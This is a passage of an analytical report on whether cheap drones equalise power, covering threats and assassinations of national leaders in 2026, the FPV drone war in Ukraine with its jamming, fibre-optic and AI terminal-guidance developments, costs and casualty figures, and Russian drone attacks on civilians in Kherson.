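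The claim that Trump has made fewer outdoor appearances amid Iranian threats is weaker. *Trump Curtails Public Events Amid Iranian Threats* (Mendoza, 2026) repeats it from Israel Hayom. The drop supposedly began after the midterm elections, when presidents have less reason to hold rallies. Two days after the story came out, Trump was standing outside the White House when a reporter asked whether he feared Iranian drones. He joked that if the drones got him, they would get the reporter too.

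An earlier Israeli warning is a reason for caution. In July 2026, Israel told Washington about a specific Iranian plot to kill Trump. WHDH reported that US agencies had not vetted the information or been tracking the plot, and that some American officials suspected Israel wanted to influence Trump's decisions about the war. An Israeli embassy spokesperson rejected that suspicion in The Jerusalem Post, saying the same critics would have accused Israel of hiding the information if it had kept quiet.

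One official described that intelligence as "low confidence" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CIA had ‘low confidence’ in Iranian threat before Trump switched planes* (2026), but the Secret Service acted on it. When Trump left a NATO summit in Ankara, he boarded one of the usual presidential aircraft, slipped out in an airport catering truck, and flew to Britain on a third plane. Bodyguards have good reason to act on weak intelligence, because they lose far more by ignoring a real threat than by reacting to a false one. Outsiders can therefore infer little from their precautions about how likely an attack was.

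The November warning has somewhat better support. Israel Hayom reports that the Americans approached Israel first. *Third Trump Cabinet member moves to military base amid Iran threats* (Frank, 2026) reports that US officials had separately concluded that Iranian plotting had reached a more advanced stage, but believed Iran still had limited ability to carry out large attacks in the United States.

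Iran very probably wants to kill Trump. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged three men over what it called an Iranian murder-for-hire scheme against him, according to GZERO Media's *Was Iran trying to assassinate Donald Trump?*. It is much less certain that Iran had a workable plan to kill him with drones. Its long-range drones cannot reach Washington from Iranian territory, so it would need people inside the United States. They would have the same trouble finding partners and keeping the plan secret as the Caracas plotters did.

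### The capture of Maduro and the killing of Khamenei

While officials in Washington worried about what Iran might do, the United States and its ally had already removed two heads of state.

In the early hours of 3 January 2026, US special forces flew into Caracas by helicopter and seized Nicolás Maduro and his wife at a fortified residence inside Fort Tiuna, Venezuela's main military complex. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 150 aircraft took part and that American intelligence agencies had spent months learning how Maduro lived and moved. By comparison, the 2018 plotters had two commercial drones and relied on a public timetable to know where Maduro would be.

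The Israeli airstrike that opened the war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. The strike also killed other top officials and relied partly on American intelligence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Israel then set out to kill as many senior Iranians as it could. Later airstrikes killed Ali Larijani, the top national security official, and Kamal Kharazi, a former foreign minister, while both were involved in negotiations with the United States.

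In July 2025 one of Khamenei's advisers also threatened Trump with a drone attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Adviser to Iranian Ayatollah Khamenei threatens drone attack against Trump*. A month earlier, Trump had vetoed an Israeli-backed plan to kill Khamenei and announced that the United States knew where he was. Khamenei therefore survived the summer of 2025 partly because Trump chose to spare him, and nobody has suggested that Iran did the same for Trump.

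In January 2020 a US drone strike near Baghdad airport killed General Qassem Soleimani, one of the most powerful men in Iran, who led the foreign operations of its Revolutionary Guards. The drone was a large military model of a kind that costs tens of millions of dollars. Iranian officials then authorised attempts on the lives of Trump, his secretary of state and his national security adviser, according to South China Morning Post's *Assassinations unleashed under Trump haunt Iran war endgame* (2026). By late 2026 Iran had been seeking revenge for almost seven years without killing any of them. A small group would presumably find this even harder, since Iran is a state with its own drone industry.

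Neither government fell when it lost its leader. Maduro's vice-president took over in Caracas, and in November Iran was still fighting and setting terms for talks. Hobbes would have expected this where a successor was ready. The killings in Iran show a problem with the hope that vulnerable leaders will bargain, because attacks can kill the people needed for negotiations. Israel had killed two of the Iranians whom the Trump administration hoped to deal with.

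### Car bombs, guns and drone makers

In August 2026 a bomb blew up the Mercedes of Vladimir Tkachuk near Yekaterinburg, in the Urals. Tkachuk runs Uraldronzavod, which makes an FPV drone called the Upyr for the Russian army. He was badly injured and his driver died, according to Al Bawaba's *Russian drone manufacturer survives assassination attempt* (2026). Investigators had not named a culprit. The use of a bomb, even against a drone maker, suggests that cheap drones may not be the best way to kill a protected person.

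The attack was part of a wider campaign. *Moscow, Kyiv assassins hunt weapons bosses* (Bussey, 2026) describes car bombings, shootings and espionage plots against executives and engineers in the drone industries of both Russia and Ukraine. Both countries produce drones in vast numbers, so a shortage of drones does not explain why the attackers used bombs and guns. A killer who has an agent close enough to learn where the target will be can often use an older weapon.

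Hobbesian equality existed before cheap drones and still depends more on guns, which have also come closer than drones to killing an American president. In July 2024 a man with a rifle wounded Trump in the ear at a rally in Pennsylvania, and two months later the Secret Service stopped another man with a rifle near Trump's golf course in Florida. The Philadelphia Inquirer's account of the Ankara flight noted that investigators have found no link between Iran and the suspects in the known attempts on Trump since 2024.

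The ability to attack leaders remains very uneven. The United States and Israel can find and seize or kill the leader of a weaker state, even one who knows he is a target. Armed groups with a foreign patron can hit a leader's house or a parade. Drone attacks by individuals and small cells have failed so far, although one man with a rifle nearly succeeded. Cheap drones may have narrowed the gap between governments and large armed groups, but the world's strongest air forces carried out the most lethal attacks on national leaders in 2026.

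### What leaders give up by hiding

By late November 2026 about six senior members of Trump's administration were living in military housing, more civilian officials than under any earlier president. RBC-Ukraine's *Trump's top officials move to military bases amid fears of Iranian attacks*, which draws on CNN, lists Rubio, Hegseth, Bessent, Attorney General Todd Blanche and the White House aide Stephen Miller. The reasons for the moves included political violence at home and foreign threats.

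Living on a base probably protects ministers from a hired gunman, and it gives guards more control over who and what comes near. It would not protect them from an enemy as strong as the United States, just as it did not protect Maduro at Fort Tiuna. Moving to a base therefore works best against weaker attackers, the ones the distribution thesis expects to gain power. A government can afford to house a few ministers on a base, but it cannot move everyone else there. If drones become a common danger in cities, the public would be more exposed than its leaders.

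The political drawbacks are harder to measure. A few earlier officials lived on bases, including the defence secretaries Robert Gates and Jim Mattis. But Reader Supported News' *Top Trump Officials Are Moving Onto Military Bases* finds no record of so many political appointees living on them at once, and warns that the practice blurs the boundary between civilian and military life. Adria Lawrence, a scholar of international studies at Johns Hopkins University, argues in AlterNet's *Trump officials move to military base housing designated for top uniformed officers* that it suggests one party owns the military. The article adds that the newcomers are straining the supply of homes for senior officers. Salon (2026) compares the arrangement to the architecture of authoritarian rule.

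That last comparison seems overstated, since officials who receive death threats have an ordinary reason to want guards and a fence. But fear may not be their only motive. According to The Daily Beast, Trump said of his officials' choice, "I'm not sure that... ah, they need to", and also said that some of the housing was very nice.

Rulers who depend on displays of strength have more to lose by staying out of public view. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that a reputation for power is power, because it attracts people who need protection. A ruler who never appears in public keeps his army and police but may lose some of that reputation. Putin seems to have understood this in May 2023, when he held the Victory Day parade on Red Square six days after the drones exploded over the Kremlin. None of the leaders in the table is known to have lost office because he hid, so this harm is still largely conjecture.

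### Whether fear changed anyone's policy

There is more evidence that threats affected Trump's policy than any other leader's, and they seem to have made him more aggressive. Before attacking Iran in February, he considered Israeli intelligence that Tehran had tried to assassinate him, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Jerusalem Post. In July he ended a ceasefire shortly after Israel presented its new warning. In November, sources told Israel Hayom that the reported drone plot had hardened his position in talks with Tehran.

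This resembles Hobbes's diffidence, but the evidence is thin. Trump had other reasons to attack, including Iran's nuclear programme, and the timing in July does not prove that the warning caused the decision. His policy also did not harden consistently. 24 Канал's *Моссад попередив США про плани Ірану вбити Трампа вибуховими дронами* (2026) reports that in mid-November he was considering whether to refrain from further strikes, as the leaders of Saudi Arabia and Turkey were urging him to do. If anything moved him, it was intelligence about a threat, much of it supplied by a state with its own views on the war. A leader's fear can thus give influence to whoever warns him, even if the people who supposedly threaten him gain nothing.

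Other leaders also refused to make concessions. Burhan rejected negotiations after the attack at Gebeit, and his army stayed away from American-sponsored talks in Geneva two weeks later, although it had objected to them before the attack. Netanyahu kept fighting Hezbollah after a drone hit his house. He agreed to a ceasefire the following month, but by then Israel had killed most of the group's leaders, and nobody has traced his decision to the drone. Bessent moved to a new home and continued to run the sanctions campaign against Iran.

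Kadhimi comes closest to the restraint that the hopeful version of the distribution thesis predicts. After drones hit his house, he appealed for calm and did not go to war with the suspected militias. He may have feared another attack, but he had already backed down twice before the drones came. In 2020 and again in 2021, his government arrested militia members and then released them after armed men from their side made a show of force in Baghdad.

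## Ukraine's front line

Attacks on leaders are rare, and each provides little evidence. The war between Russia and Ukraine provides far more, because each army launches hundreds of thousands of cheap drones a month. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, drew a conclusion from the war that comes close to the distribution thesis. Euromaidan Press' *Russian recruit reaches the front. Thirty minutes later, the drones find him* reports that he told an audience from the arms and technology industries in July 2026 that Ukraine's mastery of new technology was "such a great equalizer".

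Ratcliffe was talking about equality between two states. Whether the same drones would help a weak party without a state's backing depends on how they work, what they cost, and what else an army needs to use them.

### Why most FPV attacks used to fail

A reconnaissance drone usually finds the target first. A pilot sheltering some kilometres away then flies an FPV drone towards it, wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. Radio carries both the video and the pilot's commands.

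First-person-view (FPV) drones are hard to fly. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study from March 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It explains that FPV drones, unlike shop-bought camera drones, do not steady themselves, and that the picture can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. Operators said that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeeded only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, though highly skilled pilots managed 30 to 50 per cent.

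Jamming was a large part of the problem. A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal by broadcasting strong noise on the drone's frequencies. Russian units put portable jammers with a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so the pilot lost control just as the drone closed in. Larger jammers disrupted wider areas.

According to a report in The Times, cited by DroneXL (2026), Russian jamming made roughly 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones crash before they reached their targets. Russian jamming probably caused fewer crashes than that, since CSIS found that pilots also made mistakes, hills and buildings blocked the radio signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes brought down Ukrainian drones.

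### Fibre-optic cable and terminal guidance

One answer was to replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable, which the drone unwinds behind it. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, dates the first documented use to March 2024, when a Ukrainian radio specialist identified Russian drones flying this way. The Ukrainians copied them within about a week. (A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built one in 2022, but that 500 metres of cable then cost $1,000.)

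By January 2026 these drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres, and reported ranges have since reached 40 to 50. But the spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive. The cable also catches on trees, so pilots have to fly slowly through woodland, where soldiers have shot drones down with shotguns.

The other answer to jamming was terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks the target on the screen and a small computer on the drone then keeps it in view and steers towards it. In the version that DroneXL (2026) described in July, the pilot can hand over control up to 1,000 metres from the target, well outside the reach of a portable jammer. Guidance also helps when the target is moving fast or when the drone drops behind a hill and loses contact with the pilot.

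AI guidance went from rare to common quite quickly. In 2024 Ukraine ordered about 10,000 AI-guided drones, or 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Breaking Defense (2025) that, by her estimate, the army aimed to have AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Manufacturers did move in that direction. In September 2025, Litnarovych reported in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones—and They’re Already Winning* that Vyriy, a large drone maker, would fit a guidance module as standard to one of the most widely used models at the front.

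### What a drone and a guidance module cost

Published prices range from about $50 to $500, mostly because some are for a guidance module and others are for a whole drone. An ordinary FPV drone costs around $400, according to Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost*. The best-known guidance module, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, cost $50 to $100 in late 2025 according to RBC-Ukraine, and about $70 according to DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). Together they cost roughly $470, which is close to the $480 price that Ukraine's Arms Monitor found for a complete drone with the module on the Ukrainian state's online marketplace. TechRadar reports that a 2026 model with a much longer range costs $500, with the module as an optional extra.

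*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives a much higher price for The Fourth Law's modules, $300 per drone rather than $70. Steckler may be describing a more capable version. If $300 is now the normal price, guidance adds three quarters to the cost of a basic drone, whereas a $70 module adds less than a fifth.

### Whether guidance really quadruples the hit rate

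CSIS reports that guidance raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Steckler and others often repeat these numbers, but they come from interviews, some with companies that sell the technology. Nobody ran a trial with a comparison group. DroneXL reported a similar rise, from 20 to 80 per cent, in preliminary data from one brigade.

The most useful check is UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, which reports that all ten drones in an early test hit their targets. The 412th Nemesis Brigade then bought 100 modules and reported success in about half of its first 20 combat uses. Twenty uses are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent could easily produce that result. But they suggest that the module performs worse in combat than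 in tests, though still much better than an average pilot.

A drone that hits a tank or trench also does not necessarily strike a weak point, so it may take several hits to destroy an armoured vehicle.

Even the lower figure cuts the cost per hit by almost two-thirds. A $400 drone that gets through 15 per cent of the time costs about $2,700 per hit, while a $480 drone that gets through half the time costs $960. The older alternative, the American Javelin anti-tank missile, costs even more. Davis (2025) calculates in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that the price of one Javelin would buy more than 130 FPV drones.

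Guidance may matter even more for its effect on who can fly. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use guided drones in half an hour to a day, while flying an ordinary FPV drone well takes long practice. With the module, a beginner is more likely to hit a target than an expert used to be. This is probably the war's most important technical change for the claim that drones make the powerful and the weak equally vulnerable, because weak groups are more likely to lack experts than to lack $400.

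### How many casualties drones cause, and who is counting

Drones caused an estimated 70 to 80 per cent of casualties on both sides in 2025, according to *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu's report for the Hudson Institute. Early in the war, artillery caused about 80 per cent.

The Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, gave a still higher figure for March 2026. He said drones killed or severely wounded about 34,000 Russian soldiers that month, 96 per cent of Russian losses, while artillery and everything else accounted for 1,363. By late October, the Ukrainian military had counted 302,000 Russian casualties from drones that year, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026).

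Nearly all the precise numbers come from Ukraine's government and armed forces, which want to impress allies and discourage Russian recruits. Their method may also overstate the share of casualties caused by drones, because a drone films its own attack, while a shell landing in a wood leaves no such record. When a drone spots soldiers and artillery then kills them, both weapons contributed to the deaths. Even Molloy, a specialist, attributes about 80 per cent of casualties to small drones in one passage and states in another that artillery still causes most of them.

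Ratcliffe said that American intelligence was consistent with open-source reports from Ukraine about how quickly new Russian recruits died. He did not endorse the 96 per cent figure. It seems safe to conclude that drones cause most casualties at the front. The exact share is much less certain, particularly for Ukrainian losses, about which Ukraine publishes little.

Output figures are also imprecise. According to Molloy, more than 500 Ukrainian companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, compared with seven companies making about 5,000 in 2022. Lower estimates for 2025 are about three million FPV drones in Ukraine and two million in Russia. Some of the gap may arise because some figures count what factories could make and others count what armies received.

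### Pilots in 2026

People still fly these drones. Steckler concluded in August 2026 that drone autonomy "still requires significant pilot involvement". He found that every unmanned system in the war needed at least one human pilot, and that many needed a crew.

He gives several technical reasons. A small drone can carry only a small computer and battery, and the best object-recognition software that runs on such devices performs about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions. Software also has trouble distinguishing a working vehicle from a wreck, or a soldier from a civilian. Swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, are still immature. The head of The Fourth Law, who would profit from swarms, said in January 2026 that the state of swarming was "overstated".

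Kasapoğlu reaches much the same view. He notes exceptions, such as the Russian V2U drone, which appears to choose its own targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) also describes a one-off Ukrainian test in which fully autonomous drones reportedly killed two soldiers. The millions of other drones at the front provide evidence about cheap, piloted weapons that use a little AI at the end of the flight.

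### The sceptics' case

Scholars were arguing about whether drones had revolutionised war before most of this happened. Some writers had concluded from the fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh that drones favour attackers and narrow the gap between strong and weak. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Antonio Calcara and colleagues, studied the same wars and argued that air defences and jamming can defeat drones. It also argued that drones work well only with support from other forces and from people who have mastered difficult tactics, and that strong, well-organised armies have more of both.

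In a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay, *Back in the Trenches*, Columbia University political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that new technology had changed warfare in Ukraine gradually rather than radically. He found that losses were broadly similar to those of the two world wars, and that armies still broke through shallow, poorly prepared defences and failed against deep ones. In his view, the result depended mainly on how well soldiers used cover, dispersed and combined their weapons, as it had for a century.

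Events in the first months of the Ukraine war supported the sceptics. Meduza (2025) recounts that Ukraine lost almost all of its Bayraktars, the large Turkish drones that had impressed observers in Nagorno-Karabakh, once Russian air defences were working properly. Jamming then made the small drones less effective too. Jajcay, a disillusioned veteran of the drone war, saw jamming as an existential problem for Ukraine's drone campaign. Trench Art argues that he was right at the time, but that terminal guidance largely solved the problem in the months after he left.

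The later evidence strongly suggests that drones have substantially changed how soldiers die. Even on the lower estimates, artillery's share of casualties has fallen from about four fifths to less than a third during the war.

Loss rates can understate a weapon's vulnerability, because an army may hold back weapons that have become too vulnerable to use. By the Ukrainian General Staff's count, Russia lost 3,678 tanks in 2024 and 1,813 in 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Russia now loses more soldiers than it recruits* attributes the drop to Russia keeping its tanks away from the front.

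Biddle's emphasis on adaptation has held up better. Russia replaced massed armoured assaults with groups of two or three soldiers on foot, and both sides also began using motorcycles. European Security & Defence (2025) explains that eight soldiers in one armoured carrier are a single target, but hitting them all on four motorcycles takes at least four drones.

Fog also helps attackers evade drones. In November 2025 Russia sent a column of vehicles into Pokrovsk under several days of thick fog. Drones would normally have destroyed such a column. A year later, the daily count of Russian soldiers hit by the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate drone branch, fell from 688 to 437 when Russia attacked in fog, according to *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026).

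Davis, writing in a US Army War College journal, thinks the main change is that concentrated soldiers now attract drones from many kilometres away, even though an army must still concentrate its soldiers to take or hold a position. Davis thinks the debate over whether drones favour attack or defence misses this. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has found a reliable way around the problem, which helps explain why the front moves so slowly. Molloy's interviewees also insist that no flying drone can occupy ground.

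The two camps could argue indefinitely over whether drones are a "revolution", because the word is so loose. The sceptics' case is out of date on what kills soldiers and how armies move, but their doubts about whether drones help the weak against the strong are much better supported.

### What the smaller state gained

Ukraine has gained something. CIA director Ratcliffe said that Russia had taken only about 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in the 18 months since he took office. In Donetsk, the region where Russia has pushed hardest, it lost an average of 316 soldiers for each square kilometre it captured in early 2026, up from about 120 a year before. That spring, Russia lost more land than it took.

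Much of Ukraine's drone development began outside the state. Volunteers started the project that trains software to recognise Russian vehicles in drone footage, and small workshops and start-ups designed many of the drones. Kasapoğlu found in 2026 that non-governmental organisations were still making up for insufficient state support. Developers kept costs down by adapting software that anyone can download.

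A NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025 hinted at what a few experienced people can do. About ten Ukrainians, playing the enemy, faced an attacking force of several thousand. In roughly half a day they "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 other strikes. No real weapons were used. The NATO troops had moved as though nobody could see them, and a better-prepared force would have done better. The Ukrainians also had Delta, their army's digital battlefield map, which combines reports and video from many sources. Without it, they would have found far fewer targets.

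### What Russia copied, and what both sides need

Russia also learned quickly. The Ukrainian General Staff counted 2,330 Russian FPV drone launches a day in January 2025 and more than 10,000 a day by June 2026. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of a light attack drone with its own target-homing system. By July 2026 Russia was also fitting AI guidance to the Gerbera, a $10,000 drone originally built as a decoy, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (2026).

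The Russian defence ministry set up an elite drone unit called Rubicon in August 2024. It tests equipment, trains pilots and spreads new tactics to ordinary units. It grew from about 1,450 people in 2025 to roughly 5,000 by spring 2026.

Ukraine still had an advantage of about 1.5 to 1 in FPV drones in mid-2026, according to Oleksandr Syrskyi, then its commander-in-chief, who warned that the lead might not last. CSIS found that either side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, though encryption protects software for longer. Once both sides have the same weapon, the larger side's money and manpower start to give it an advantage again.

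Holding a front with drones is also expensive, even though each one is cheap. Russia launched about 301,000 FPV drones in June 2026, and Ukraine launched about 450,000. At $400 each, Ukraine's drones would cost about $180 million for that month, not counting pilots, reconnaissance drones or ground stations. A government with rich allies can find that money. A village militia could afford a few drones and might frighten its neighbours with them, but it could not afford enough to hold a front.

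Skilled units also cause a disproportionate share of the casualties. The Unmanned Systems Forces, which had about 20,000 members by Kasapoğlu's estimate, struck more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). The figure is the branch's own and includes wounded men, but if it is even roughly right, a small, specialised part of the army caused a large part of the losses. Terminal guidance makes the last few hundred metres easy for a beginner, but crews must still find the target, keep batteries charged in winter and hide the pilot, whom both armies now treat as a priority target.

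CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms made 96.2 per cent of the drones the country's armed forces used in 2024, but Molloy describes an almost total dependence on China for magnets, motors, microelectronics and processors. Kasapoğlu notes that China makes 90 per cent of the world's supply of one crucial type of magnet. Russia buys from the same suppliers, and both sides have bought their fibre-optic spools in China.

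China has banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine. The components evidently still arrive, but a stricter ban might stop them. Steckler thinks even the United States could not mass-produce autonomous drones without alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives do not yet exist. An FPV drone is cheap and simple enough to count as democratic by George Orwell's rule, but its users depend on factories that one very powerful state could stop from supplying them, and weaker buyers could do less about that.

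The evidence from the front therefore supports a limited version of the distribution thesis. Cheap drones let a medium-sized state with outside money and an active industry deny victory to a larger one, but they do much less for anyone without those advantages.

### Soldiers and their own governments

The two armies are almost equally vulnerable. Ukrainian commanders describe a "kill zone" that extends 20 to 25 kilometres on either side of the line of contact.

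The fighting has not eased, although it should have if being vulnerable made people show restraint. Rushton (2026) reports in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* that Russia had its highest monthly losses of the war in October 2026 and lost 2,980 soldiers in one day on 8 November. He was writing as American, Ukrainian and Russian negotiators finished a round of peace talks in Abu Dhabi, and he notes that Russia has stepped up its attacks before earlier negotiations. Soldiers in the kill zone attack on the orders of people who are mostly somewhere safer.

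A drone gives a soldier much more power over enemy soldiers but very little over his own government. He depends on the army for explosives, spare parts and information about targets. If his unit rebelled, it would face other units with the same drones.

Soldiers still have some influence because they can decline to enlist. Syrskyi said that Russian losses in the first half of 2026 exceeded recruitment for the first time. In Moscow, the number of people willing to sign military contracts fell by a third that spring. Drones kill so many volunteers that, for now, the Kremlin depends more on people's willingness to enlist. This is evidence against the concentration thesis, at least in the short run, although nobody has shown that the shortage has given Russians any say over the war.

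Ukraine is short of soldiers, and CSIS found that its commanders broadly agree that machines should eventually replace people in direct combat, in order to save lives. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces reportedly captured a Russian position using only aerial drones and ground robots. If machines do replace soldiers in combat, Ukraine's government will need fewer people willing to fight for it, and so will any other government that copies the method.

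Civilians near the front have gained the least from cheap drones. Ukrainians told Hudson Institute researchers that Russian drone pilots have used civilians in Kherson as live targets for training.

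## Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson

Kherson is a city in southern Ukraine, on the right bank of the Dnipro River. Russia captured it early in the 2022 invasion and lost it that November, when Russian troops withdrew to the left bank. The river has been the front line there since. Russian pilots fly small drones from across the river at pedestrians, cyclists, cars, buses and ambulances. Residents call the attacks a "human safari".

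Soldiers on both sides of the war have drones, but the civilians under attack in Kherson do not. Their experience is important evidence on whether cheap drones make people more equal.

### How the attacks began and spread

The most thorough investigation is *They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. It found that drones had occasionally hit civilians around Kherson before July 2024, when systematic attacks began. In mid-August 2024 the region's governor counted about 3,300 drone attacks in 30 days, which killed seven people and injured 112. By October 2026 the governor was reporting up to 6,500 strikes a week, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast*. That is about eight times the 2024 rate, but it is a peak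 figure, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same things.

By May 2025, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine had documented drone attacks in Kherson and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of the Dnipro River. Five months later, the commission (2025) reported attacks using the same methods along more than 300 kilometres of the river, in three regions.

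Russian forces also attack civilians with drones away from the river. For a study published in 2026, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, collected statements by Ukrainian local officials, prosecutors, police and emergency services from August to December 2025. It kept only those that specified both an FPV drone and a civilian target, and counted 117 strikes in seven regions, including 47 in Kharkiv, 27 in Donetsk and one in Kherson.

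The sample's count of one strike in Kherson is far too low, and the institute acknowledges that it has seen substantial evidence of many more. Pilots there mostly use camera drones that drop explosives, which officials may not call FPV drones. The sample therefore shows that attacks on civilians happen along the whole front, but not how common they are in any one place.

The attacks also reach further than before. Russian forces now use larger "mothership" drones to carry FPV drones part of the way. The institute reports that one such attack hit a dormitory in the city of Kharkiv, more than 35 kilometres from the front, in October 2025. In January 2026 Russian pilots began using drones with satellite internet terminals to attack vehicles, including civilian ones, on highways 25 to 100 kilometres behind the front.

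### What the pilots could see

Most of the drones in the commission's first investigation were commercial models that soldiers had altered to drop explosives. These drones can return and attack again. Pilots occasionally used drones that explode on impact. Both kinds send live video to the pilot.

The commission could see much of what the pilots saw because Russian Telegram channels published the drone footage, often with background music. It examined more than 300 videos and established where 124 of them were filmed. It also interviewed 91 people, including victims who appeared in the videos. Most of the attacks took place in daylight. The targets were visibly civilian, and the commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the scenes of the incidents it investigated.

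In January 2025, a 47-year-old woman was walking her dog in Antonivka, a settlement near Kherson, when two drones approached. She tried to hide under a bush, but the drones dropped explosives on both sides of her, leaving her with a concussion and shrapnel wounds.

In August 2026 Ukrainian police released a video of a drone stalking a 52-year-old market vendor, according to RFE/RL's *'Human Safari'* (2026). He told RBC-Ukraine that he had held up his vegetables to show the pilot what he was selling. The drone attacked anyway and injured him. RFE/RL's *Ukrainians In Kherson 'Hunted' Daily By Russian Drones* describes other recent targets, including a mechanic cycling to work and a rubbish truck.

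Some Russian units and their supporters try to justify such attacks by declaring a "red zone". In October 2024 a Telegram channel posted a map of one and announced that drone teams would destroy any transport inside it. The Institute for the Study of War found that the official channel of a drone group in the Kherson area had posted similar warnings, calling any vehicle in the zone a legitimate target. International humanitarian law requires armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers, even if they have told civilians to stay off the road.

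In Kherson, pilots have used their drones' live cameras to chase individuals down the street. A live camera should help a pilot avoid killing the wrong person, as the institute points out, but its precision protects civilians only when the pilot wants to spare them.

### Legal findings and the question of orders

In May 2025 the commission concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity, meaning that the killings were part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. It also found that they had committed the war crimes of attacking civilians and committing "outrages upon personal dignity" by publishing videos of the victims. In its view, the main purpose of the attacks was to spread terror.

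In its October report, the commission added a finding of forcible transfer, a crime against humanity, because the attacks had made life so dangerous that thousands of people had to leave. It concluded that the units acted under a centralised command and followed a coordinated policy of driving civilians out. The commission interviewed another 226 people and examined more than 500 videos for the report, which also covered deportations from occupied areas.

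The evidence that Russian drone pilots knowingly attacked civilians is very strong, because much of it comes from the pilots' own cameras. The evidence about orders is less direct. The commission of inquiry inferred a policy from the use of the same methods over a large area for more than a year, the resources this required, and the posts urging residents to leave. The commission cannot convict anybody, and it heard only one government's side, since Russia does not recognise it and left 35 written requests unanswered.

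A ceasefire in October 2026 supports that inference. Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's General Staff, announced that his forces would stop firing on the Kherson front on 27 October, according to Meduza's *Russia announces October 27 ceasefire on southern Ukraine’s Kherson front* (2026). UN monitors recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the Kherson region while the ceasefire lasted, though mines continued to hurt people. If the pilots had been acting on their own initiative, some would probably have continued. This suggests that commanders can stop the attacks when they choose, though the evidence is not conclusive because the ceasefire was short and covered every weapon.

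The Institute for the Study of War suggests several military motives for the attacks. Empty villages are easier for Russian troops to enter, attacks on roads cut off places near the front, and pilots get practice on moving cars and small windows. The first motive fits Kharkiv and Donetsk better than Kherson, where Russian troops would have to cross a wide river to enter an empty town. Practice for pilots may matter more in Kherson.

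In September 2026, Ukraine sent a case against ten Russian soldiers to court over drone attacks on civilians, medics and rescuers in 2025, according to Daily News' *До суду скерували справу проти 10 військових рф за дронові атаки* (2026).

### How many people the drones have killed

Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts of the Kherson region between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. By October 2025, local authorities had reported more than 200 dead and more than 2,000 injured since July 2024 across the three regions the commission studied.

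UN monitors separately count the casualties they can verify. In October 2024, short-range drones killed 17 civilians and injured 127 in the Ukrainian-held part of the Kherson region, according to the United Nations in Ukraine's *Protection of civilians in armed conflict* (2024). The latest national figures, from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), are 68 civilians killed and 380 injured by short-range drones in October 2026.

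That was fewer than in September, when they caused 562 casualties, according to EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026). Casualties near the front reached a record in June 2026, with 89 people killed and 588 injured, according to UN News (2026). The article does not make clear whether short-range drones caused all or only most of these casualties.

Short-range drones account for a smaller share of civilian casualties than they did a year earlier. In September 2025 they killed 54 civilians and injured 272 in the Kherson and Donetsk regions, according to Most (2025), a local news site. Those casualties alone made up 29 per cent of all civilian casualties in Ukraine. In October 2026 short-range drones caused 19 per cent of civilian casualties nationwide. Long-range missiles and drones caused 55 per cent that month and glide bombs dropped by aircraft caused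 18 per cent, so expensive weapons that only a state can operate still cause more civilian casualties than small drones do.

All weapons together killed six civilians and injured 105 in the Kherson region in October 2026. The UN monitors note that this was lower than in previous months, perhaps partly because of the ceasefire. *'The basement saved me'* (ABC News, 2026) gives a much higher figure from local officials, who said in September that Russian attacks killed or injured around 20 people a day in the city, which would be about 600 a month. The monitors count only what they can verify, and October included several quiet days, but this hardly seems enough to explain the difference. The officials' figure may describe the worst periods.

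By either count, most strikes do not hurt a civilian. Even if drones struck in October at only half the peak rate the governor reported, fewer than one strike in 100 caused a verified civilian casualty. The campaign affects far more people through fear than through injury, because nobody who goes outside can tell which drone will attack them.

### How residents protect themselves

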